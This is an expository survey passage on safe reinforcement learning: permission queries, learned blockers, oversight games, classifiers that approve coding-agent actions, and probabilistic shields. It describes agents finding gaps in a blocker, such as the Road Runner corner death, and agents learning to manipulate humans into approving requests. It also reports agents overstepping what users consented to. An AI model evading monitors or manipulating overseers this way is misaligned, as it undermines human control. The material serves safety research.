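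Both rules needed almost as few questions as the best possible order in 6-by-6 grids with random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, over 200 trials for each setting. With 14 carpets, finding the best order took about 41 seconds per question, and the two rules took a small fraction of that time. Each carpet can be free, locked or not yet asked about, so 14 relevant carpets give nearly 4.8 million situations to plan for. The second rule was a little slower than the first but a little closer to the optimum. It also came closest in 10-by-10 grids with 40 carpets, where Zhang and colleagues limited the search for routes and blocking sets to five seconds.

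### What these methods take for granted

Both methods require a complete and correct model of the building. If the model omits that b1 scrapes the floor when it moves, the linear program will accept a plan that scratches the floor, and the robot won't ask about scratches because it doesn't foresee any. The ban on unsafe states is also absolute, so a plan with a one in a thousand chance of brushing against the carpet counts as no better than one that crosses it. For uncertain worlds, Zhang and colleagues suggested limiting how much time the robot may spend in unsafe states instead of banning those states outright.

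They also assumed that the answer about one feature gives no information about another. If the user minds all boxes or none, this assumption only wastes questions. It is more dangerous when two changes are harmless separately but not together. An owner asked separately about leaving the inner door and the outer door open may say yes to both, and the cat could get out if the robot leaves both open. They further assumed that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. If a visitor moves b1, every later state differs from the starting state in an unknown feature, and the robot has no permitted plan left.

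The methods treat every answer as final and true. If a user is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is about 40%. When the user wrongly says no, the robot has to take a detour, but a mistaken yes puts a bad entry on the whitelist. People also differ in how much they know, which *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) takes into account. At each step, its robot either carries on or calls a human operator, and it learns from recorded data to consider the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to improve progress. That should avoid some useless calls, but an expert can still give a wrong answer.

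Finally, the user has to understand the question. In both papers, the robot and the user share a ready-made list of features. "May I change door d2?" doesn't specify whether the robot will shut the door again, and the user's answer might depend on that. In the 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues considered letting the robot ask whether it could open a door temporarily. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) varies the format of the question between parts of the environment. In four simulated settings, this helped an agent learn to reduce side effects with fewer requests for feedback. But the agent learns a reward function instead of a list of permissions, so the method gives up the hard guarantee.

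### Asking in an unfamiliar world

An agent doesn't need a known model if a competent person is always available. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. If it tried them to find out, it could be stuck with low reward before it learned the answer. It can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

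The agent keeps a whitelist of state-action pairs, which records what the mentor did in each unfamiliar state where the agent asked for help. At every step, a learning rule proposes an action. If the mentor took that action in a similar enough state on the whitelist, the agent takes it too. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and adds the pair to the whitelist. It also asks at random moments in familiar states, to improve the learning rule.

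How much tolerance is safe depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a state at distance d from its own, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L × d, for some constant L. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure distances between states perfectly. The assumption is reasonable for two rooms that differ in the colour of the curtains, but less so if the distance measure puts an empty box close to a box of glasses.

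Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's total regret compared with the mentor and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps it runs. Eventually it does about as well as the mentor and hardly ever asks, but this can take a very long time. If states have n dimensions, both totals grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, an agent that runs for a million steps asks in about 3% of them if n is 1 and in about 53% if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues said the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggested that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

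### Wanting a yes

An agent that asks people to extend its whitelist stands to gain if they agree. Turner's agent could notice that several rewarding plans required the same unlisted change and ask for permission to make it. Turner wanted a way like this to add entries after training, since a fixed list could leave people stuck with a tolerable but mediocre result. But he thought the agent should be indifferent to whether people approve its request, because otherwise it might manipulate them.

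Suppose the robot loses one point per step, and permission to cross the carpet shortens its trip from 20 steps to 4. If the owner says yes to a plain question half the time, the robot expects to lose 12 points. If the owner says yes nine times out of ten during a phone call, asking then reduces the expected loss to 5.6 points. A reinforcement learner that can choose when to ask will therefore learn to ask during phone calls. It could also describe the change in flattering terms or keep asking. If each request independently has an even chance of approval, four requests get at least one yes about 94% of the time. The robot can learn these tactics without anyone designing them, and the resulting entry stays on the whitelist after the call ends.

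Turner did not say how to make an agent indifferent to the answer, and the simple ways cause problems. Giving the robot 16 points after every no makes both answers equally good, but then it will ask about the carpet even when a no is certain, because asking still earns 16 points. Taking away 16 points after a yes also makes the answers equal, but then the robot has no reason to ask. A fixed reward for either answer, based on how often people grant such requests when asked plainly, avoids both problems as long as someone has a good estimate of that rate and the robot can't influence it.

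It is safer if the agent doesn't control the questioning. In Zhang and colleagues' 2018 method, a separate calculation picks the question before the robot moves, and the robot doesn't choose the wording or the timing. The 2020 method is also nearly indifferent to the answers, because it aims only to finish in few questions, whether it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If it could influence the answers, a no about the rug would even serve that aim better than a yes, because a no ends the questioning at once. But this protection depends on the simple set-up. An agent that learns how and when to talk to people as part of its task again has an incentive to influence their answers.

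### When asking is the agent's own choice

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that chooses whether to ask. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action, and the agent either takes it or asks. At the same moment, a human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. An agent that never asks therefore takes every action the policy proposes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot would have to leave the carpet alone if it never asked.

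Safety then depends on the agent's incentives. Overman and Bayati proved that if an agent gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the human is no worse off, under two conditions. When either player changes behaviour, that player's own value must change by the same amount as a quantity both players share, and the human must not benefit merely from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, and the result is then obvious. If each player's reward also contains a private part of up to κ per step, the human can lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, that is 40 points.

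The grid-world test deducted 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. A request that brings effective oversight is therefore worth the combined 0.2-point penalty if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4%. The fixed policy had learned a route that later filled with lava in three places, and the simulated human could only substitute a random action that avoided the lava. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching lava, but it still asked in about 28% of steps, which would be a lot for a real supervisor.

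They also trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks held back from training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that such a pair can learn to divide the work when the training reward marks which states are risky. No people took part, so the experiment shows little about whether people would stay attentive or answer well. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) studies permission prompts in software and adds a third option to acting and asking, which is to refuse outright.

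A request can also give the human information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) explores this in a version of the game where each side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose one action in ten is dangerous and the agent can tell which. If it asks about 90% of the dangerous actions and 10% of the safe ones, half of its requests will be about dangerous actions, so the human has good reason to look closely. If it asks equally often about both, the chance of danger stays at 10%, so the human learns nothing about the danger from being asked.

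## Can a program learn to approve actions in the human's place?

A person who checks every action before it happens can stop harm that nobody thought to put on a list. But a learning agent may try millions of actions, too many for anyone to check. Researchers have therefore tried to train a program on the person's decisions and let it take over the checking.

### Blocking an action before it happens

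*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts a program between the agent and its environment. The agent sends each action to this program, which either passes it on or stops it. The program also controls the state and reward that the agent sees next. Because the agent needs no changes, a person can use the same program with any learning method.

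In their example, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 200 for entering lava and gets 0 elsewhere. When the agent moves from one safe square to another, the program passes the move to the environment. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move and reports back that the agent is still on the same square and has lost at least 200 points. The agent has no information about whether a person or the environment produced this result, and it becomes less likely to try the step again.

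The program also stores the square and the step in a table, so it can block the same step next time without help. Once the agent has tried every catastrophic step, the person can stop watching. Abel and colleagues also proved a limit on how much value an agent can lose when the person knows the task only approximately.

They tested blocking in a simplified version of Pong, where they defined exceeding a paddle speed limit as a catastrophe. An unprotected agent learned to respect the limit over 400,000 actions, but its total score over that period was about five times worse than the protected agent's. This shows that blocking need not disrupt learning. No person took part because a short program could check the speed, so the test doesn't show whether a program can learn what to block.

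A table also doesn't work when the agent observes through a camera, because no two images are exactly alike. For such cases, Abel and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a classifier trained on the person's decisions.

### Training a blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built such a classifier, which they called a blocker. Their scheme has six steps:

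1. An untrained agent starts playing a game, slowed down so that a person has time to react.
2. The person watches every frame and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person blocks it, a safe action goes to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The program records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. The researchers train a neural network on these records. For each proposed action, it outputs a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the action resembles those the person blocked.
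5. They choose a threshold, and the blocker stops every action that scores above it.
6. The person leaves, the game returns to full speed, and the blocker oversees the agent for good.

The blocker can mistakenly stop a harmless action (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a missed block). Lowering the threshold causes more false blocks and fewer missed ones. Saunders and colleagues cared most about avoiding missed blocks, so they started with a very low threshold and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

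A blocked action also needs a replacement. In Pong, the replacement was always to move the paddle up. In Space Invaders, the agent made the same move without firing. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again until the blocker accepted its choice. The blocker always accepted the action it scored as least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move.

This approach works only if someone can still prevent the harm at the last moment. With a fast car, as with the robot rolling towards the vase, the person has to recognise the danger earlier. A program with a model of the car could calculate when to brake, but a blocker has only the person's examples. Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing catastrophes that the agent could always escape at the last moment.

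### Results in three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues chose some outcomes to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, and the blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours.

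Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not seen, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is a good result, but the problem was very easy because the blocker only had to recognise a paddle near the bottom of the screen. The blocker had two convolutional layers with four filters each, which was small even in 2017.

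### Why penalties alone did not work

Saunders and colleagues compared this with an agent that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but ran without blocking after the first phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but it never stopped causing them altogether.

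In Pong, the agent kept re-entering the forbidden zone because it forgot to avoid it. A table of Q-values keeps its entry for a bad action until the agent tries that action again, but a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so learning about one situation can change its behaviour in another. Once the agent avoids the zone, it stops receiving the penalty, and further training gradually erases what it learned. It then has to enter the zone again to relearn it.

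To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often a protected agent still attempted a catastrophe after mastering Pong:

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. During learning, the agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. A blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

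### How an agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can score more points than on the harder second level. An agent that happens to find a death the blocker misses will therefore learn to repeat it.

Saunders and colleagues' first full attempt at a Road Runner blocker held the death rate down for about 16 million frames. Then the rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The corner looks different from the rest of the road, which is probably why the blocker failed to stop the agent there. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

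The agent found a gap in the blocker through random exploration and learned from the reward to exploit it, without needing to understand the blocker. This makes it risky to trust a blocker's score on recorded data, because the agent keeps producing new situations and returns most often to the ones where a missed block earns reward.

### How much human time would harder games need?

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a blocker with a simple formula:

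C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one frame, ρ is the number of frames watched for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

Collecting the examples took little human time because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After it learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, so training a blocker takes more human time when the agent is better behaved.

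Something similar happened in Space Invaders. After the person blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the left edge, away from the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to see it try to shoot all three, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

"Trial without Error" estimated that a human would have to watch an agent learn Montezuma's Revenge for at least a year. The game has many rooms with ledges to fall from, and an agent in 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the pace in Pong, watching would take two and a half years. The estimate depends on how slowly agents explored then, and an agent that learned from fewer frames would need less supervision.

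### From a blacklist to a whitelist

The blocker in this scheme learns a blacklist. It learns to recognize catastrophes and allows everything else, including a bird waiting in an unfamiliar corner. A whitelist would allow only actions that the program confidently judged acceptable.

Lowering the threshold achieves part of this. If the blocker's scores are accurate probabilities, stopping every action with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe allows only those that are at least 99.9% likely to be acceptable. But a neural network can give a very low score to an image unlike any it was trained on, so a learned whitelist must also check whether a person has already judged something similar. The corner would fail that check, and the agent would have to stop or ask.

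Saunders and colleagues suggested something similar to save time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could take a break while the agent explored familiar rooms and return when the agent was about to enter a new one. The program that calls the person back would then have to recognise every new danger, so this changes which program has to be reliable.

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) tried a version of this in a small grid with water that kills the agent. In surroundings where it has never asked for guidance, the agent always pauses and offers two possible actions. A simulated parent picks one, accepts either or rejects both. After f questions in the same surroundings, the agent pauses with probability p^f. It still pauses about 90% of the time after ten questions if p is 0.99, but only one time in eight after three questions if p is 0.5.

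An ordinary reinforcement learner died about 2,300 times before it found the best policy. Frye and Feige's agent died 15 times on average with p at 0.5. With p at 0.99, it died 0.6 times on average and asked roughly 49 questions. The agent still doesn't quite use a whitelist, because it counts questions about a place rather than approvals of an action. After asking about going up or left, it may later go down from the same place without asking. The parent was also a program that never made a mistake.

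### What do the error rates mean in practice?

Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are catastrophic. A blocker that misses 1% of the catastrophic actions lets 10 through. If it also stops 5% of the 999,000 harmless ones, it makes 49,950 false blocks. Only about one block in 50 is then justified, so a person reviewing the blocks would mostly see false alarms and might stop reading them carefully.

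The blocker would have to miss less than 0.1% of the catastrophic actions to keep the expected number of catastrophes in the million below one. By a standard rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 catastrophic test cases with no misses. The Pong training set had 120 catastrophic cases. Even with 3,000, the result would apply only to an agent that wasn't discovering new ways past the blocker.

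Figures from a working system show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves a coding agent's actions in the user's place. A fast first stage is set to block when in doubt. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions and releases most of the false alarms. Actions that the first stage should have blocked but didn't never reach the second stage, so the second stage can only add to the missed blocks. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to the same imaginary million actions.

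| Approver | Missed blocks | False blocks | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 66 | 84,915 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 170 | 3,996 |

The rates of missed blocks are based on only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, so the true rate for both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some code, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its shared history.

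A careful person would do better than a 17% miss rate, but people who approve actions all day are not careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but the gap is very large.

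This is a problem for the original scheme as well as an argument for automation. Saunders and colleagues needed accurate decisions to train on, and mistakes in their own labels weakened the Road Runner blocker after only a few hours of watching. A blocker trained on the testers' decisions would have learned to approve almost everything.

### Approvals, corrections and demonstrations

Approving or blocking is only one way for a person to judge actions. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated tasks, one with a robot pushing a box across floors it might damage and one with a car that might splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. The agent used the feedback to learn a penalty for side effects, so nothing blocked its actions.

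| Feedback | What the person does | What the agent concludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | Judges random actions and rejects any with a side effect | Rejected actions are all equally bad | Mild and severe harm look the same |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | Everything else is fine | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Correction | Watches the agent, stops it and names an acceptable action | Every other action in that state is bad | Someone has to watch constantly |
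| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | Its own plan is bad wherever it differs | No information about places the person didn't visit |

Corrections needed the fewest examples. Strict approval also worked well after about 500 judgements, partly because random questions covered more of the environment. Demonstrations helped, but even a large number of them did not always remove the side effects. Strict approval did worse in rooms where every route damaged some floor, because the agent couldn't tell which damage was mild.

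Corrections and demonstrations are the most like a whitelist because they lead the agent to treat one action as acceptable and all others as bad. The agent can easily rule out acceptable actions as a result. For example, if a person steers a robot around the left side of a rug, the robot also treats going around the right side as wrong.

Approvals avoid this mistake, but Saisubramanian and colleagues pointed out that people may find it hard to judge an action without knowing what the agent will do next. None of the methods worked well when the agent's description of the world left out the relevant fact. A robot that doesn't register the type of floor can't learn to keep its box off the rug, however good the feedback is.

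### Judging clips instead of live actions

By 2026, some researchers were collecting the person's judgements outside the real environment. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses a video game in which a car should drive quickly without touching the grass. The researchers first trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action. A person then drove for about five minutes inside this learned simulator, deliberately including some unsafe driving. Because a simulated crash does no harm, the person could provide examples of the catastrophes whose scarcity had made the earlier blockers so laborious to train.

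Next, the person compared 500 pairs of short clips. For each pair, they said whether each clip was safe, and only if both were safe did they say which they preferred. A reward model learned from the answers. It gives each clip a total score R, and the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If only the first clip is safe, the training target for P is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, the target is 0.75. A score difference of about 1.1 meets the 0.75 target, but training toward a target of 1 keeps widening the difference. The reason for a preference therefore affects how far apart the scores end up, and safety tends to outweigh speed. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues suggested that explanations might make a person's decisions easier to learn from.

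The feedback took about 66 minutes, and the agent took no unsafe steps in the real game during training. A conventional agent that learned by driving in the real game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. Once deployed, the car trained with safety reasons almost never touched the grass, but it scored lower than one trained on plain preferences because it slowed down for bends.

The figure of zero excludes the collection of data to train the world model. For that, the researchers played 600 episodes in the real game and sometimes drove unsafely on purpose. For a physical robot, they suggested collecting the data with foam barriers or plastic cups, or using records of past failures.

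Wrong answers about safety did much more damage than wrong answers about style. The car stayed safe when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it became unsafe when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Two people who judged the same clips disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip, though they had skipped many unclear ones.

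Once on the road, the car simulates many possible sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model and follows the one with the highest score. Nothing blocks its actions if the model is wrong. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the car drive much worse. When Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars, giving one danger more weight often made the car hit another more frequently.

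### Programs that step in and correct

Recent work on physical robots has focused more on saving people's time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a robot can train under constant human supervision, and replaces the supervisor with an automatic system. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the agent learns when it needs help, so people give fewer demonstrations.

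The learned model in *UniIntervene* (2026) predicts when a robot has stopped making progress. It then looks up a promising situation from earlier human interventions and steers the robot towards it. This raised success rates on several handling tasks and greatly reduced human intervention. The main burden on supervisors in these tasks was slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. These results therefore don't show that a program that is good at getting a robot unstuck can also prevent rare disasters, which was the purpose of the Atari blocker.

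*StepSafe* (2026) is closer to that purpose and also deals with timing. During training, a monitor sees a recorded run one action at a time, with everything that came before. It earns credit for stepping in while the harm can still be prevented, and none once the harm has happened. This could help with dangers that a person has to recognise early, such as the fast car, provided the recordings contain such cases.

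In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned program decides when to take over from the robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control. Unlike the fixed Atari blocker, it keeps learning alongside the robot, so it can adapt as the robot's behaviour changes. A person can still take over if something goes wrong.

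## Can permitted actions be computed from a model of the environment?

A person can approve a single safety requirement instead of judging individual actions, and let a program calculate a shield from a model of the environment. A shield maps each state to the set of actions the agent may take there. In the 10-by-10 vase room, the shield supplies all 400 yes-or-no marks.

### Working backwards from the danger

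Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield plans ahead because some actions have to be taken before anything has gone wrong, such as braking a car that is heading for a cliff.

Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The tank must never overflow or run dry. At 95 litres, opening the valve would not make the tank overflow within a second, but 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

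The program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game against an environment that always does the worst thing the model allows. It starts with every state that meets the requirement, then removes each state in which every available action might lead out of the set. This can leave other states without a safe action, so the program repeats the step until no more states are removed. In the remaining states, the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to stay in the set. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model.

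### Allowing a small risk

On slippery ground, a shield that forbids every action with any chance of an accident may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. A probabilistic shield permits actions up to a risk limit δ. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

shield(s) = all actions a with risk(s, a) ≤ δ

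Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. V(s′) is the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the agent acts as safely as it can.

Suppose a strip of ice lies across a robot's path, with firm ground on both sides. The strip is two squares long and ends at a cliff. The robot can stand still on firm ground but not on ice. Whenever it tries to leave an icy square, it has a 10% chance of slipping one square towards the cliff instead. Its owner accepts a 5% risk of a fall.

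| Robot's position | Action | Risk of falling on this step | Risk of ever falling | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ground | Step onto the inner ice | 0 | 1% | Yes |
| Firm ground | Step onto the edge ice | 0 | 10% | No |
| Inner ice | Continue to firm ground | 0 | 1% | Yes |
| Inner ice | Move to the edge ice | 0 | 10% | No |
| Edge ice | Continue to firm ground | 10% | 10% | No |
| Edge ice | Move to the inner ice | 10% | 10.9% | No |

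Stepping onto the edge ice can't cause a fall by itself, but it puts the robot where every move carries a risk of at least 10%, so the shield blocks that step. On the inner square, the robot falls only if it slips twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If it slips once and ends up at the edge, no action there meets the limit, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits only the least risky one, which is to continue to firm ground.

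### Three ways to enforce the set

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies shields by how they handle a forbidden action. For example, an agent might move forward with probability 50%, left with 30% and right with 20%, when the shield forbids moving forward.

Masking leaves only left and right, and their probabilities are scaled up to 60% and 40%. In Q-learning, the update then takes the maximum over only the permitted actions in the next state, so the value of a forbidden action never influences what the agent learns. The learning method has to accept a mask, and the program has to check the actions in advance. If the program can verify only one or two actions in time, the agent has little to explore.

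Replacement, which the Pong blocker used, swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one after the agent has chosen. With a random substitute, the agent in the example goes left 55% of the time and right 45%. The substitute can also be a fixed emergency action, such as braking, which helps when there is no time to check the alternatives. Replacement works with any agent, even one that has finished learning, but the designer must decide what a learning agent should learn from a step it didn't choose. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalising the forbidden action or crediting it with whatever reward the substitute earned. If it gets the substitute's reward, the agent's best policy may include forbidden actions, because the shield replaces them with good ones. Penalising forbidden actions doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them either, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

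Projection replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. If a robot proposes to drive at 8 km/h and the limit is 5, it drives at 5. This keeps as much of the original choice as possible, but it requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for speeds and steering angles but may not exist for actions like "turn left" and "open the door". Projection also distorts exploration, because every proposed speed above the limit becomes exactly 5, so the agent tries the limit far more often than the speeds below it.

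### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

The 5% limit applies to each decision separately. The shield permits every crossing by the inner ice, each with a 1% risk of a fall, so the chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The risk formula assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after the current step, but the shield doesn't enforce this.

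An owner would probably prefer to limit the total risk, but a shield that does this needs memory. Suppose a route has three hazards, each with a 10% chance of an accident, and the robot can avoid the first two but not the third. Taking one avoidable hazard brings the total risk to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27%. Under a limit of 20%, the robot may take the second hazard only if it avoided the first, which a map from states to actions can't express.

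Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (May 2026) that even a shield with a memory cannot always permit all acceptable behavior while blocking all unacceptable behavior. Their counterexample has five states. In a version with vases, a robot enters one of two rooms on the toss of a coin. Each room has a shortcut that is certain to break a vase, and the owner accepts a 50% chance of a breakage. A robot that takes the shortcut only in the left room is acceptable, and so is one that takes it only in the right room, but a robot that takes the shortcut in whichever room it enters always breaks a vase.

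When the robot is in the left room and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. Blocking the shortcut interferes with an acceptable robot, but permitting it in both rooms lets through a robot that breaks a vase every time. Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with any acceptable agent. With a limit of 0, the original kind of shield can do both.

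They then compared several compromises. An optimistic shield is built on the assumption that the agent would have made the safest choices everywhere it didn't go. It permits both shortcuts, which exceeds the limit. A pessimistic shield is built on the worst-case assumption and permits neither. Intermediate shields permit one shortcut and can't permit anything more without exceeding the limit. Heck and colleagues work towards such shields from logs of an agent's behaviour, adding one recorded choice at a time and keeping it only if the worst case stays within the limit. The order matters, because a useless choice added early can use up the allowed risk that a useful one would need.

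The table shows how this worked for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety. The limit on crashes was 20%.

| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of the drone's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| No avoidable risk | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on each step | 24% | 100% |
| Built from logs, with a limit on the total | 20% | 66% |

In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, the per-step shield had no effect, and the agent failed 48% of the time. Other thresholds would have given different results, but Heck and colleagues describe the threshold as hard to tune. The shield built from logs kept its guarantee in every test, though only for a fully known MDP.

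### From a model to a mask

Pranger and Könighofer blame the limited use of shields on missing software and on the work of writing a formal model. Their library, TempestPy, connects the calculation to standard training programs. For grid worlds built with their extension of MiniGrid, a popular collection of small test environments, the whole process takes three steps:

1. A program translates the grid world into a formal model of its states, actions and probabilities.
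2. The user supplies a requirement, such as never entering lava, and a risk limit. Before training starts, the library calculates the risk of every action in every state.
3. At each step of training, the software looks up the current state and passes the agent a mask.

In one test, an agent had to pass lava on slippery tiles, with a 10% chance of sliding sideways. Shielded agents with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% entered the lava only a few times and learned the task early. An unshielded agent eventually did reasonably well, but it kept falling in throughout training. In another test, an opponent patrolled the grid. The model included every move the opponent could make, and the shield permitted only actions with no risk of capture. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the opponent kept catching the unshielded agent.

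The results, each averaged over five runs, show that the software works when the model is correct. Here the model was certain to be correct because the program generated it from the environment itself. For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that converts the agent's observations into the model's states. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but someone has to decide what is irrelevant. The library also stores every state separately, so it can handle only small models. The user must also choose how many steps ahead to look. One of Pranger and Könighofer's code examples counts only accidents within 15 steps, so the calculation would ignore any later ones.

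### Shields for uncertain and learned models

In practice, the chance of slipping has to be estimated from trials. If the true chance is 10%, 20 trial steps still have a 12% chance of producing no slips. A shield that used the resulting estimate of zero would treat the edge ice as perfectly safe.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. If the robot slips in 2 of 20 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the slip rate runs from about 1% to 32%. At 32%, the inner crossing has a 10% risk of a fall, so the shield blocks it. More data makes the shield less restrictive by narrowing the range. With 10 slips in 100 trials, the upper end is about 18% and the risk is about 3%, so the shield permits the crossing.

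Their shield also limits the total risk by giving the agent a violation budget. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, may not exceed its remaining budget. This solves the problem of the two rooms because the robot must assign the budgets before the coin toss. It can assign all its risk to one room and none to the other, but not all of it to both.

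The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, which they do with a chosen level of confidence (95% in the experiments). It also needs one of two assumptions, because trials alone can't rule out an event that has never happened. Either the possible transitions are known in advance, or every possible transition has a known minimum probability. In the tests, shields based on these ranges met their safety threshold, while shields based on single estimates often missed it when there were few or a moderate number of samples. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide to build a robust shield.

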